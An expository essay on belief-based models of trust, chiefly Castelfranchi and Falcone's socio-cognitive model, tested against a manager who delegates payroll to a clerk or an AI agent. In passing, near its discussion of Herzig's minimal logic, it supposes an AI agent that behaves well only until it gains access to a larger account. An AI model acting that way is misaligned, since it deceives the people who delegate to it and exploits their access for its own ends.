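# Belief-based models of trust, and whether anyone can hold the required beliefs about an AI system's motives

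## What does it mean to say that trust is made of beliefs?

Trust is the attitude of someone who depends on another party, could be harmed by doing so, and still expects that party to do what is needed. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed various accounts of this attitude. Belief-based models hold that trust consists wholly or largely of beliefs about the other party, chiefly that it can do what the situation calls for and that it intends to. This sounds close to common sense when the other party is a person, but it is awkward for AI systems because it is far from settled whether they intend anything.

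In the literature, the trustor is the party who trusts and the trustee is the party who is trusted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a trustor has to accept being vulnerable to the trustee and rely on the trustee to be competent and willing to do what they are trusted to do. Some risk must remain, because nobody would need to trust a trustee who was guaranteed to perform.

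The running example is a manager who no longer wants to do her firm's monthly payroll herself, so she hands it to a clerk. Later she reassigns it to an AI agent, a program built on a large language model that can open the timesheets, work out wages and tax, and send the payment file to the bank without asking her at each step. In both cases, the action is running the payroll and the goal is that the staff receive the correct pay on time.

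### Who trusts whom, to do what, and for what

Trust involves a trustor, a trustee, an action and a goal, though in ordinary speech it seems to involve only the first two. An employer may trust her clerk with the payroll but not with negotiating the office lease, so trust depends on the action. Less obviously, it also depends on the goal, even when the trustor, trustee and action stay the same. If the clerk is quick but careless, she can trust him to run the payroll when all she wants is to get some file to the bank before the deadline, but not when she wants every figure to be right.

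Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, writes trust as a four-place relation, R(A, B, φ, G), where A is the trustor, B the trustee, φ the action, and G the goal that makes the action worth having. He takes the idea from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two researchers at Italy's National Research Council whose socio-cognitive model is the best-developed belief-based account. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that someone without goals could not care how anything turned out, and so would have nothing to trust anyone for. They therefore require the trustor to be a cognitive agent, meaning one with goals and beliefs. The trustee need not be one, although the 2000 paper deals only with trustees that are. So calling an AI system the trustee leaves open whether it has a mind.

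Many philosophers use three places instead of four, leaving out the goal, while Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves, in their 2010 book *Trust Theory*, describe a five-part relation that adds the context. Chen also concedes in a footnote that some trust fits none of these schemes, since one person may trust another generally, without any particular task in mind. But delegated work like the payroll fits the four places well.

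### Attitude, decision and act

The essay *On Trust* lists "I decided to trust her" among phrases that its writer finds odd. Beliefs are supposed to depend on evidence rather than on a decision. Yet such phrases usually make sense, because the word "trust" can refer to an attitude, a decision or an act.

The attitude is the manager's view of the clerk with respect to the payroll. She may hold it for years without acting on it. She makes the decision by weighing that attitude against what she stands to lose. The act is delegation: she makes the clerk's action part of her own plan, stops doing the payroll, and books a holiday for the last week of the month. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust in the first sense, the attitude, as "the mental counter-part of delegation". They add that the attitude comes in degrees but the decision does not, since the trustor either hands over the task or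 keeps it.

The decision also depends on more than the attitude. Castelfranchi and Falcone give each trustor a personal threshold of acceptable risk, and allow that some possible damage may be too great to accept however unlikely it is. A manager might let a clerk run the payroll for a firm of five but, with the same opinion of that clerk, refuse to delegate the payroll for a firm of five thousand. Delegation also doesn't prove that the attitude is present. If the manager has the flu on payday, she may give the job to whoever is in the office. So counting the people who use AI agents reveals only a little about whether people trust them.

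The manager with the flu relies on someone. To rely on a thing is to act on the assumption that it will perform, whatever one thinks of its motives, if it has any. People rely on chairs not to collapse and on the weather not to turn, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes that many philosophers deny that this is trust. The usual test comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s began much of the present debate. She held that people are disappointed when something they merely relied on fails, but may feel betrayed when someone they trusted does. The manager may be annoyed if a formula in the payroll spreadsheet breaks, but she may feel betrayed if the clerk has been padding his own hours. On the common view, trust is reliance plus some further factor, and most of the philosophical debate is about what that factor is.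 Monitoring the trustee tends to drive out trust, so a manager who checks every line the clerk enters relies on him to type but hardly trusts him.

It is an open question which side of this line the AI agent falls on. Chen argues that talk of mere reliance has become less plausible as people have grown more vulnerable to AI systems. He grants that vulnerability alone is not enough to make the argument, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them. The rest of his case depends on the claim that AI systems, unlike tornadoes, have states directed at things in the world.

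Trustworthiness differs from all of these because it is a property of the trustee, in this case the clerk. Trust can exist without it, and it can exist without trust. The manager may trust an embezzler because his record has been clean for ten years, or refuse to trust an honest man because he fidgets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance because it rests on good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded because its target really is trustworthy. The manager's trust in the embezzler is justified by his clean record, but it is not well-grounded.

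The same entry also uses a thinner notion, on which a trustee is trustworthy for a given trustor if and only if that trustor can trust it. This notion is convenient and makes trustworthiness relative to the trustor. It also brings trustworthiness closer to the attitude of trust, so someone might wrongly infer a fact about the trustee from the trustor's lack of a belief.

### Wanting, intending and having a motive

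A clerk who is good at his job but bored by it may fully intend to run the payroll on the 25th without caring whether his colleagues get paid. He wants his own wage and a quiet afternoon. He intends the action but doesn't desire its goal. If trust requires beliefs about motivation, it matters whether those beliefs are about the trustee's intentions or the trustee's desires.

Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied how people distinguish desires from intentions. One clue is what the person wants or intends. People can want anything, including world peace or a win for somebody else's team, but they can intend only their own actions. In a sample of American newspaper and magazine prose, the words after a verb of intention ("intend", "plan", "decide") referred back to the person intending in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for verbs of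 desire ("want", "wish", "hope"). Malle and Knobe also asked 109 students to fill in missing verbs. For "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by midnight", 94 per cent chose a verb of desire, and for "I ___ to be back by midnight", 82 per cent chose a verb of intention.

Another clue to whether a state is a desire or an intention is its place in a person's reasoning, since desires typically go into deliberation and intentions come out of it. A further group of 206 students read about Carl, who had some feeling or plan about making a large donation to charity. When the donation was presented as the result of his wish to look generous, 97 per cent chose a verb of intention, compared with 43 per cent when he was still wondering about it and knew little about charities. Malle and Knobe present all this only as evidence about how English speakers use words, but it is useful here because a trustor's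 beliefs about a trustee are framed in these everyday concepts.

The last difference is that an intention involves commitment. Someone can strongly want to scream at the boss and have firmly decided not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), following Michael Bratman, describes an intention as more than the strongest desire. This is why the manager can plan around what the clerk intends to do, but would be foolish to plan around what he merely wants to do.

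In the payroll example, the distinction roughly matches the one between action and goal. The clerk runs the payroll himself, so he can intend to do it. But whether the staff receive correct pay on time also depends on the bank and on the people who filled in the timesheets. He can want the staff to be paid correctly and on time, or intend to do his part in bringing that about, but strictly speaking he can't intend the outcome itself.

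Anscombe's *Intention* (1963) has a grimmer version of the bored clerk. A man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he intends to pump and neither intends nor desires the poisoning, but he does poison the household intentionally, since he knows what his pumping will do. Anscombe then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are merely by saying what they are. Her question matters just as much for a machine that can produce fluent sentences about its own aims.

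"Motive" is the loosest of these words. Some writers use it narrowly. In *The Unity of Motive*, Güver (2024) takes an agent's motives to be her "focal desires", the ones whose satisfaction marks the completion of what she set out to do. He is arguing against criminal law's habit of giving great weight to intention and very little to motive. Here the word covers whatever moves an agent to act, whether desires, intentions or values. In this sense the bored clerk has many motives, but concern for his colleagues' rent is not one of them.

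### Beliefs, odds and feelings

The view takes its name from Falcone and Castelfranchi's *A Belief-Based Model of Trust* (2004). It holds that when the manager trusts the clerk to run the payroll, her trust consists of certain beliefs about him, held in light of something she wants. Among these beliefs, the central ones are that he is able to run it and that he has decided and intends to do so. The manager therefore needs what Castelfranchi and Falcone call a theory of the trustee's mind. Several philosophers defend a simpler, related view, that trust is a single belief that the trustee is trustworthy. They argue that it seems impossible to trust someone to do something while believing that he will not do it.

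A rival account retains the expectation but doesn't require a theory of mind. The sociologist Diego Gambetta held that to call someone trustworthy is to say that he is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with him. Chen states the rule formally. Let m be the probability the trustor assigns to the trustee's performing the action, and n the threshold she has set; she trusts if and only if m ≥ n. On this account, an AI agent poses no special problem. The manager needs the agent's track record and an estimate of m, and the agent's motives matter only insofar as they change that estimate.

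The economist Oliver Williamson concluded from this way of thinking that if trust is only a probability used in a calculation, the word adds nothing and economists should give it up. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept the conditional but deny that trust is only a probability. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is to be walked home by a boy from her brother's school. The father will ask his son what the boy is like rather than how probable an assault is. He will know that the boy's character is relevant and the colour of the boy's car is not, and a probability alone can't explain why.

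Their better argument, which does not depend on how fathers talk, is that the same probability can justify different responses. Suppose a manager puts the chance of a correct payroll at 95 per cent. She might have doubts because the bank's system sometimes rejects the file, or because she suspects that the clerk pads his hours. She could deal with the first problem by arranging a backup at the bank, and with the second by talking to the clerk or replacing him. Some managers would delegate in one case and not in the other. A defender of the probability view could fairly reply that she only needs more probabilities, one for each way the payroll can go wrong. But one of those would be the probability that the clerk means to do the job honestly, which is a belief about his motives.

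On the other main rival view, trust doesn't have to be a belief. Some accounts treat it as an emotion that directs attention towards the evidence in the trustee's favour and away from the rest. Others treat it as a stance. Richard Holton, for example, describes a readiness to treat the trustee as a responsible person and to feel betrayed by failure. *Contextual Trust* (2023) summarises C. Thi Nguyen's view that trust is a settled disposition not to question whether the thing will perform. A manager could take up Nguyen's attitude to an AI agent without any opinion about its motives, but it is unclear whether that would still be trust in the sense she cares about on payday.

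*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) compares five models of trust, including Stephen Marsh's, which treats trust as a probability, and Daniel McAllister's, which bases trust partly on emotional bonds. In its comparison, only Castelfranchi and Falcone's model includes the trustee's willingness as a component of trust. This component makes their model demanding when the trustee is a machine. Chen describes a sceptic who holds that trust is above all a belief that the trustee has the right intentions. The sceptic concludes that we should wait to judge whether AI systems can be trustees, because so much is unresolved about whether they have wills or intentions.

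The payroll manager can't wait long, because the staff expect to be paid at the end of the month. She can judge the clerk by his word, his record and her lifetime of practice in reading other people, but for the AI agent she has a record and whatever its makers and outside researchers have found out about why it acts as it does. If trust needs a belief about motives, can anyone hold that belief about a machine whose motives, if it has any, people can inspect only in part?

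## Which beliefs does the socio-cognitive model require?

The manager needs to know which beliefs the model requires before she can tell whether she holds them about the AI agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (1998) for researchers on multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that pursue goals and hand tasks to one another. They treated trust as a kind of bet. They began with people's reliance on objects and tools, and worked up to the trust people place in each other because of morality and reputation. Two years later they published a list of seven beliefs.

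### The seven beliefs

For Castelfranchi and Falcone, a manager who trusts her clerk to run the payroll, so that the staff receive the correct pay on time, believes the following:

1. Competence: the clerk is able to run the payroll and is useful for getting the staff paid.
2. Disposition: he will actually run it.
3. Dependence: she needs him to run it, or is at least better off relying on him than not.
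4. Fulfilment: the staff will receive the correct pay on time, thanks to him.
5. Willingness: he has decided to run the payroll and intends to do so.
6. Persistence: his intention is stable, because he has no serious conflict about the task and isn't the sort of person who keeps changing his mind.
7. Self-confidence: he knows that he can run the payroll.

The dependence belief is as much about the manager as about the clerk. The dependence is strong if she can't do the payroll herself, and weak if she could but prefers to leave it to him. This belief also helps explain why she doesn't trust the excellent clerk at the firm next door to run her payroll. She may think well of him, but she doesn't depend on him for anything.

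Castelfranchi and Falcone call the fulfilment belief "trust that", as opposed to trust in somebody. A person can generally trust that something will happen without trusting in anybody. For example, a new employee may trust that her wages will arrive without any idea of who or what sends them.

Castelfranchi and Falcone defend the self-confidence belief only with the remark that it is hard to trust someone who doesn't trust himself. A better reason for this odd-looking requirement is that people rarely decide to do what they think they can't do. A clerk who is able to run the payroll but doubts that he can may never decide to run it, or may give up at the first error message.

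The first four beliefs make sense for any trustee, including a spreadsheet. The manager can believe that a formula is able to work out the tax and that it will do so every time she opens the file. The last three make sense only for a cognitive agent, one with goals and beliefs of its own. Disposition, the belief that the trustee will do what she needs, is a belief about a mechanism when the trustee is a spreadsheet. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that it becomes a belief about willingness when the trustee is a cognitive agent, because such an agent has to intend an action in order to do it. Willingness and persistence are therefore the form disposition takes in a trustee with a mind.

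This makes the AI agent hard to classify. If it isn't a cognitive agent, the manager needs only the first four beliefs, and she could support most of them by testing it. If it is one, she needs all seven. *Trust Theory* requires only that the trustee can cause some effect through its behaviour. The trustor, by contrast, must be a system that we interpret as having beliefs and goals. This test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such interpretation the intentional stance. If the same test determined whether a trustee is a cognitive agent, the AI agent might qualify simply because people interpret it as having beliefs and goals.

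The book also weakens the sense in which the model "requires" these beliefs. Castelfranchi and Falcone present explicit beliefs as an ideal case and allow that much everyday trust is routine or merely felt, with the same components present only tacitly. That is plausible, since a manager who has worked with the same clerk for ten years has probably never thought about the clerk's self-confidence. But if tacit beliefs count, it is harder to establish that a trustor lacks one.

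Researchers who use the model tend to shorten the list. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) reduced it to willingness, competence and safety, meaning that the trustee poses no threat. They included these three beliefs in their instructions to four language models, which assessed fictional conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student. After the student missed a second deadline without asking for help, GPT-4o judged that both were still willing to make the arrangement work but that the professor now doubted the student's competence. Because the instructions supplied the categories, this is hardly evidence for the theory, but it does show how one episode can weaken one belief without changing another.

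### Trust in the clerk and trust in the circumstances

The manager is also counting on the bank to accept the file, the timesheets to arrive, and the building to have electricity, none of which depends on the clerk. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore divide her overall trust into an internal part, which is trust in the clerk's competence and motivation, and an external part, which concerns his opportunities and possible obstacles. Someone who says "I completely trust him, but the task is impossible" has high internal trust and low external trust.

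The manager's opinion of the clerk and the safeguards around him can compensate for each other. If the bank's software blocks any payment far above last month's, she can hand the payroll to a clerk she thinks less highly of. If she thinks very highly of him, she can accept a clumsier system with less monitoring. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a manager who relies on safeguards still trusts, although more of her trust is in the software and the bank.

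The parts also affect each other. A good clerk notices that payday falls on a bank holiday and sends the file a day early, so a higher opinion of his ability should raise the manager's estimate of his opportunities.

### The dispute with the probability view

Castelfranchi and Falcone also use the division into internal and external trust to argue against reducing trust to subjective probability, the trustor's own estimate of how likely the trustee is to perform. They direct this argument at Gambetta, the sociologist James Coleman and Williamson. Williamson had denied that trust had anything to do with the case of a girl who lets a boy accompany her and risks an assault. In his view, she had either miscalculated the risk or failed to think of a polite refusal in time. He allowed the word "trust" only for very special relations between family, friends and lovers.

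Castelfranchi and Falcone answer this with their example of the anxious father. They also use it against Coleman, who agreed that information matters to such decisions. They object that his theory can't predict which information matters.

They also argue that a probability alone gives a trustor little to act on. Suppose the manager learns only that her clerk has a 60 per cent chance of getting the payroll right. They joke that someone in her position can do little but touch wood. If she also has beliefs about why he might fail, she can send him on a course, ask for a promise, draw up a contract or check his work. An economist can explain some of these measures as changes to the clerk's rewards, but a course changes his abilities, and a promise helps only if he is the kind of person who feels bound by it.

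These arguments succeed against a theory in which trust is only a single number. But a careful defender of probability could say that a fact is relevant when it changes the estimate. The chance of an assault is higher given that the boy is violent, but no higher given that his car is red. She could also build a causal model in which training raises ability and ability raises the chance of a correct payroll. The clerk's intentions would be among the causes, however, so she would still need beliefs about his mind. Castelfranchi and Falcone are therefore right that the probability comes from beliefs about the trustee, but they haven't shown that trust contains anything a sufficiently detailed set of probabilities couldn't represent.

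They also claim that people may decide differently when the overall probability is the same. They attribute the difference to people's heuristics and personalities, so this is a claim about how people behave. Someone who simply weighed probabilities against gains and losses would decide the same way in both cases unless the losses differed too, as they often do. If the bank rejects the file, the manager finds out the same day, whereas a clerk who is padding his hours will try to hide it and may do it again next month.

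*Trust Theory* objects to equating trust with predictability, citing the case of "a very bad service but a sure one". A clerk who is certain to get the payroll wrong is perfectly predictable, but nobody would trust him with it. Gambetta's definition can avoid this objection because it concerns the probability that someone will do something helpful or at least harmless.

Researchers also disagree about which situations involve trust. The psychologist Morton Deutsch limited trust to cases where the trustor could lose more than she could gain. Gambetta and the economist Michael Bacharach added that trusting must give the trustee a selfish reason to let the trustor down. Castelfranchi and Falcone reject both restrictions. Handing the clerk the payroll may give him a chance to steal or a chance to earn a promotion, and they would call it trust in either case. They make the same point about colleagues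 who share a goal and have no reason to cheat each other, but still rely on each other to do their parts. If they are right, whether to trust an AI agent is still a question even when the agent has nothing to gain by failing.

### From beliefs to a degree of trust

Having objected to reducing trust to a number, Castelfranchi and Falcone go on to calculate one. They build it from the strengths of separate beliefs:

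degree of trust = opportunity × ability × will-do

will-do = intention × persistence

Each term is the credibility, from 0 to 1, of one of the trustor's beliefs. Opportunity is the belief that circumstances will allow the clerk to run the payroll and so get the staff paid. Ability is the belief that he can run it, and will-do is the belief that he will. The second line applies only when the trustee is a cognitive agent. Dependence and self-confidence don't appear in the formula. The fulfilment belief appears only indirectly, since the product roughly measures how strongly the manager should expect the clerk's work to get the staff paid.

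Suppose, purely for illustration, that the manager gives opportunity 0.95, ability 0.9, intention 0.8 and persistence 0.9. Then:

will-do = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

degree of trust = 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.72 ≈ 0.62

None of her beliefs is weak, but her degree of trust is only modest because each doubt lowers it further. Strong beliefs also can't make up for a very weak one. If she were certain that the clerk didn't intend to run the payroll, her degree of trust would be zero no matter how able he was.

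Suppose she has a second candidate, whose ability she puts at 0.8 and intention at 0.9. The total is again about 0.62, but the manager should treat the two clerks differently. The first knows the work but may not be motivated to do it, so she might ask him what is wrong, offer him more money or look for someone else. The second is keen but makes mistakes, so he needs training in the tax rules, which a pay rise can't replace.

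Castelfranchi and Falcone say that "credibility" expresses both how probable the trustor thinks something is and how much she trusts that belief. These can differ. The manager might assign 0.8 to her belief about a clerk's intention because she has known him for ten years, and 0.8 to her belief about an AI agent's intention because she has no idea and wants to be generous. Castelfranchi and Falcone don't explain how to combine the two into one value. The simplest course is to treat the values as probabilities, which a comparison with a probability threshold also requires.

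### When to delegate

Whether 0.62 is enough depends on the stakes. Let a correct payroll be worth 10 to the manager, in free time and peace of mind, and let a failed one cost her 20, in penalties and angry staff. If p is the probability of success, delegation is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 20

This holds when p is above 20/30, or about 0.67. At 0.62 the expected gain is about 6.2 and the expected loss about 7.7, so she should keep the payroll.

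The rule simplifies Castelfranchi and Falcone's, which they state in words as a comparison between the risk the trustor accepts in case of failure and the utility she expects in case of success. They add that the full equation is more complicated, because she also has to consider other trustees and other courses of action. The simple rule assumes that keeping the payroll herself is no burden, but she would find it one in the last week of the month.

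Even so, it shows what would change her decision. If the bank never rejected a file, opportunity would rise to 1, but the total would only reach about 0.65, still below the threshold. If a conversation with the clerk raised her estimate of his intention from 0.8 to 0.87, the total would just pass the threshold. She could also reduce the damage from a failure. If a colleague checked each file before it went out and this cut the damage from 20 to 12, the threshold would fall to about 0.55, and she could delegate without changing her beliefs about the clerk.

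The limit on acceptable damage is separate from the simple rule. Under that rule, delegation is worthwhile if p is high enough, however large the possible loss. If the loss were 2,000 and the gain still 10, the manager would need p to be above 0.995, which is demanding but not impossible. A limit on damage applies whatever the value of p. If an emptied payroll account would bankrupt the firm, she may refuse to let anyone control it alone, however large the gain. For an AI agent with access to the bank, such a limit can rule out delegation before any question about motives comes up.

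### Are the factors independent?

Multiplying the four values gives the probability of success only if the beliefs are independent, meaning that learning about one gives the trustor no information about the others. Castelfranchi and Falcone state this assumption, but their own account gives reasons to doubt it. They point out that an able trustee can create better opportunities, and the self-confidence belief in their model suggests that people's view of their own ability affects what they attempt. Greater ability can also make a trustee less likely to persist. For example, an overqualified clerk may get bored and leave sooner than others.

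The manager's original values are compatible with any probability of success from 0.55 to 0.8, depending on how the four factors are related. The chances of a problem are 0.05 for opportunity, 0.1 for ability, 0.2 for intention and 0.1 for persistence. If these problems never occur together, the chance that one of them spoils the payroll is their sum, 0.45, so the probability of success is 0.55. If they overlap as much as possible, the payroll fails only when the clerk's intention does, so the probability of success is 0.8. The threshold of 0.67 lies inside this range, so the manager's decision may depend on these relationships, which the formula leaves out.

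One repair is to make each value conditional on the ones before it. The manager would ask how likely the clerk is to intend to run the payroll, given that he is able to and has the opportunity, and then how likely he is to persist, given that he intends to. The product is then correct whether or not the factors are independent. Persistence nearly has this form already, since nobody can persist in an intention he doesn't have. But conditional estimates are harder to make, particularly for an unfamiliar kind of trustee.

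### Rational trust

A trustor can do all of this arithmetic with made-up values. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore ask separately whether the attitude is rational and whether the decision is. The attitude is rational when good evidence and sound inferences support its beliefs. They call the unsupported part "faith". The decision is rational when it rests on a rational attitude and the degree of trust is high enough for the risk the trustor perceives. So the manager could rationally trust the clerk at 0.62 and still rationally keep the payroll.

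This lets them distinguish several things people mean by trusting too much. A manager is over-confident if she thinks better of the clerk than her evidence warrants, or if she judges him correctly but takes too large a risk. If she has checked sixty of his past payrolls, found nothing wrong and ordered another audit, she has more well-founded trust than she needs and is being too cautious. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise her to stop looking for evidence when more of it would not improve the decision enough to justify gathering it. Trusting too little also does harm, because people turn down good trustees, check others so often that the checks interfere with their work, and impose too many rules on them.

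In a footnote they allow that rational trust can come from repeated experience, without any understanding of the process behind it. This fits uneasily with a model that requires a theory of the trustee's mind. If a clerk has run twelve correct payrolls, that is a good reason to expect a thirteenth, but a weaker reason to believe that the clerk intends to keep doing the job honestly, since an embezzler waiting for an opportunity could have the same record. This leaves open how far a track record should raise or lower the intention value, which is a pressing question for AI agents because they can build up long records quickly.

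### The model in modal logic

The seven beliefs are in ordinary prose, and some of them overlap. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, a paper that Castelfranchi co-wrote, reduced the model to four conditions and expressed them in modal logic, which adds operators such as "believes that" to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". In their notation i is the trustor, j the trustee, α the action and φ the goal. The trustor trusts the trustee here and now if and only if all four of these hold:

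- Prefᵢ Eventually φ: she prefers futures in which the goal comes about.
- Belᵢ ¬After(j:α) ⊥: she believes that the trustee is capable of the action. (The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction. In this logic, a contradiction follows an action only if nobody could perform it.)
- Belᵢ After(j:α) φ: she believes that whenever the trustee performs the action, the goal results.
- Belᵢ Prefⱼ Does(j:α) ⊤: she believes that the trustee prefers to perform the action now, which is how the logic represents an intention. (The symbol ⊤ stands for something that is always true, so the formula adds no requirement about the result.)

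The third condition is very strict when written this way, since a single possible rejection by the bank would make it false. Herzig and colleagues mention a more elaborate version in which the action only has to make the goal more probable. They also classify capability as external, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone had counted competence as internal. They probably do so because capability here means only that the action can take place, which depends partly on circumstances.

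The persistence belief is no longer required, because an intention to act now has no time to lapse. But the manager who books her holiday on the 1st needs the clerk to run the payroll on the 25th. For such cases, Herzig and colleagues define dispositional trust as the belief that from now on, whenever certain conditions hold, the trustee will be able to do the action, will intend to do it and will achieve the goal by doing it. They find the conditions for intention the hardest to specify. A trustee might be willing because he expects a reward, obeys a norm or is altruistic, but none of these motives is necessary. A trustee who is willing in general may also be the wrong person to trust on a given occasion. For example, if the clerk is eager to please the manager but wrongly believes she wants to hold back this month's wages, she has a reason not to leave the payroll with him.

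These definitions make trust all or nothing. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini brought back some gradation in *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust* by separating plausible beliefs from certain ones and defining comparative trust.

In *A minimal logic of trust*, Herzig looks for the simplest adequate logic of trust, where trustees may be people or artificial agents. He describes the world by a set of statements, each true or false, such as "the payment file is at the bank". An agent is able to perform an action if it controls every statement the action concerns. It is willing if it attempts to change every statement the action is supposed to change and none that the action is supposed to leave alone.

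On this definition, an AI agent that tries to send the payment file and leaves everyone's account details alone is willing to run the payroll. The manager could find evidence of this willingness in a record of what the agent did, without a theory of its inner life. But the definition doesn't cover why the agent makes the attempt. An agent that wants the staff paid and one that is behaving well until it gets access to a larger account would both count as willing this month. *Social Trust* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2001) describes a stronger kind of trust that involves the trustee's benevolence or its intention to adopt the trustor's goals, and the two agents differ in those respects.

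## Must the trustor believe that the trustee wants the goal?

The manager would prefer an AI agent that wants the staff to have their money over one that is only waiting for access to a larger account. But she may not have to believe that her agent wants the staff to have their money in order to trust it.

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who model minds in formal logic, hold that the trustor must believe that the trustee wants the goal. They present this requirement as part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition of trust and use it to argue that certain machines are untrustworthy. But the willingness belief in Castelfranchi and Falcone's list concerns only the action, not the goal. If Bringsjord and Govindarajulu have strengthened the original requirement, their argument may cover fewer kinds of trust than it seems to.

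### Performing, intending and wanting

A trustor could believe simply that the trustee will perform the action (the disposition belief). She could believe that he intends to perform it (the willingness belief). Or she could believe that he wants the result she is after, or wants to help bring it about (the goal condition).

Suppose the clerk means to send the bank a practice file, and the manager knows that he has mixed up the folders and will send the real one. She can count on the staff getting their wages, but it would be strange to say that she trusts him to pay them. So when the trustee has a mind, believing that he will do the thing isn't enough for trust. People sometimes do things by mistake, so Castelfranchi and Falcone slightly overstate the point when they say that such an agent has to intend an action to do it. But trust still requires the intention, since the clerk's mistake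 is what makes "trust" the wrong word here.

Occasionally trust seems to need even less than the disposition belief. The philosopher Victoria McGeer describes parents who leave their teenagers the house or the car. The parents think the teenagers may well abuse this trust, but hope it will make them more responsible in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such "therapeutic trust" as an unusual case. The parents' behaviour makes sense if they act trustingly now so that they can hold the attitude of trust later.

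More ordinary cases cast doubt on the goal condition. A woman takes a taxi to the station to catch the 9.15 train. The driver is paid by the mile, so he gains nothing if she catches the train and would gain a little by taking the ring road. She knows this and has no reason to think he cares about her train, but she looks at her phone instead of watching the route. If she later found out that he had taken a longer route to raise the fare, she would probably feel cheated rather than unlucky. That is close to the reaction Baier used to distinguish trust from mere reliance, and the passenger can feel cheated without ever having believed that the driver wanted her to catch the train.

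Now suppose a friend is driving her to the station, where she will catch a train to a job interview in another city. He would be quite happy if she missed the train, because he doesn't want her to move away. But he has promised to get her there, so he sets his alarm for six. If she knows all this and goes to bed without booking a taxi, she trusts him, arguably more than she would need to trust a friend with nothing to lose.

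The goal condition also doesn't guarantee that the trustee will act. Another friend may badly want her to get the job but assume that she is taking the bus. If she knew only that he wanted her to catch the train, she would be foolish to wait for him at the kerb.

### What Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote

With i for the trustor, j for the trustee, α for the action and φ for the goal, the two requirements look like this:

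- Castelfranchi and Falcone: Trustᵢ(j, α, φ) → Belᵢ Intendⱼ(α)
- Bringsjord and Govindarajulu: Trustᵢ(j, α, φ) → Belᵢ [Desireⱼ(φ) ∧ Desireⱼ(α in service of φ)]

Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula expresses the willingness belief. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hold that the trustor believes both that the trustee wants to achieve the goal or help achieve it, and that the trustee wants to perform the action to serve that goal.

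The trustee now has to want the trustor's goal. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu have also replaced the intention to perform the action with a desire to perform it. Taken literally, the bored clerk who intends to run the payroll without wanting to fails this requirement, while a clerk who would love to run it but has decided not to meets it. They say they are extracting only one part of a longer definition, so they could add an intention without contradicting themselves.

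The 2000 paper gives their version little support. The goal in it is the trustor's own, and Castelfranchi and Falcone say only that her theory of the trustee's mind may "possibly" include goodwill and morality. In the logical version by Herzig and colleagues, which Castelfranchi co-wrote, the trustee's preference is likewise for performing the action, not necessarily for its result. Castelfranchi and Falcone also hold that people can trust tools, and if that is right, trust doesn't always require a belief about what the trustee wants.

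In the notation for the degree of trust, the term for intention includes the goal as well as the action, probably only to identify the action. A defender of the goal condition could instead read the term as "intends to do α in order to achieve φ", but the surrounding prose doesn't favour this reading. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe that factor of the formula as a belief about the trustee's "actual performance", and they define the action from the start as one that produces the goal.

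Bringsjord and Govindarajulu cite the 2001 chapter *Social Trust*, not the 2000 paper. The chapter describes trust in benevolence or goal adoption, which does resemble their condition. But Castelfranchi and Falcone call this a "stronger form", which implies that there is a weaker form in which the trustor needn't think the trustee benevolent. They add that the stronger form supports the belief that the other person is harmless. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the sentence where they describe the stronger form under the term "social trust".

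*Trust Theory* similarly discusses adoption, along with concern and betrayal, in a section headed "Genuine Social Trust", near the end of the chapter on the general model. So the socio-cognitive model includes a version of the goal condition, but as a distinguishing feature of one kind of trust. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu apply the condition to every case in which one agent trusts another with an action and a goal.

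### Adopting someone else's goal

An agent adopts another's goal when it makes that goal its own because the other has it. If the clerk learns that the manager wants the wages to arrive by the 25th, and aims for that date because she wants it, he has adopted her goal. He may do this because he likes her, because he wants to keep his job, or because his contract requires it. Someone can therefore adopt a goal without caring about it for its own sake.

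Writing alone about trust and reciprocity, Castelfranchi objected to economists who held that trusting people means expecting them to return a favour. He argued that trustors expect the other's reasons for adopting their goals to prevail, and that those reasons can include altruism, self-interest, reciprocity, norms and affection. He said this is true even of "genuine" trust, so a selfish motive alone doesn't exclude the clerk who wants only his wage.

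Many philosophers use "desire" broadly, for whatever leads an agent to pursue something. This broad sense gives Bringsjord and Govindarajulu their best reply to the awkward cases. They could say that the reluctant friend wants the woman to catch her train because she wants to catch it, even though he would prefer her to stay, and that the bored clerk wants his colleagues to receive the correct pay because otherwise he will lose his job.

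The reply works less well for the taxi driver. If the passenger tells him about the 9.15 and he hurries in the hope of a tip, he has adopted her goal. If she only names the station, he can't have adopted her goal of catching a train he doesn't know about. At most he has adopted the goal of getting her to the station, which is hardly different from the action of driving her there.

The goal condition is therefore more demanding the further the goal lies from the action. The manager wants the file to reach the bank so that the staff receive the right wages, and she wants that so that they can pay their rent and don't resign. A clerk who intends to run the payroll almost certainly wants the file to reach the bank, but he may have no view about whether anyone resigns. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist, writes in the foreword to *Trust Theory* that he spends money every month trusting that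 his employer will deposit his salary on the last Thursday. His employer presumably wants to pay him, but it would be odd to make his trust depend on whether it also wants him to be able to afford what he has bought.

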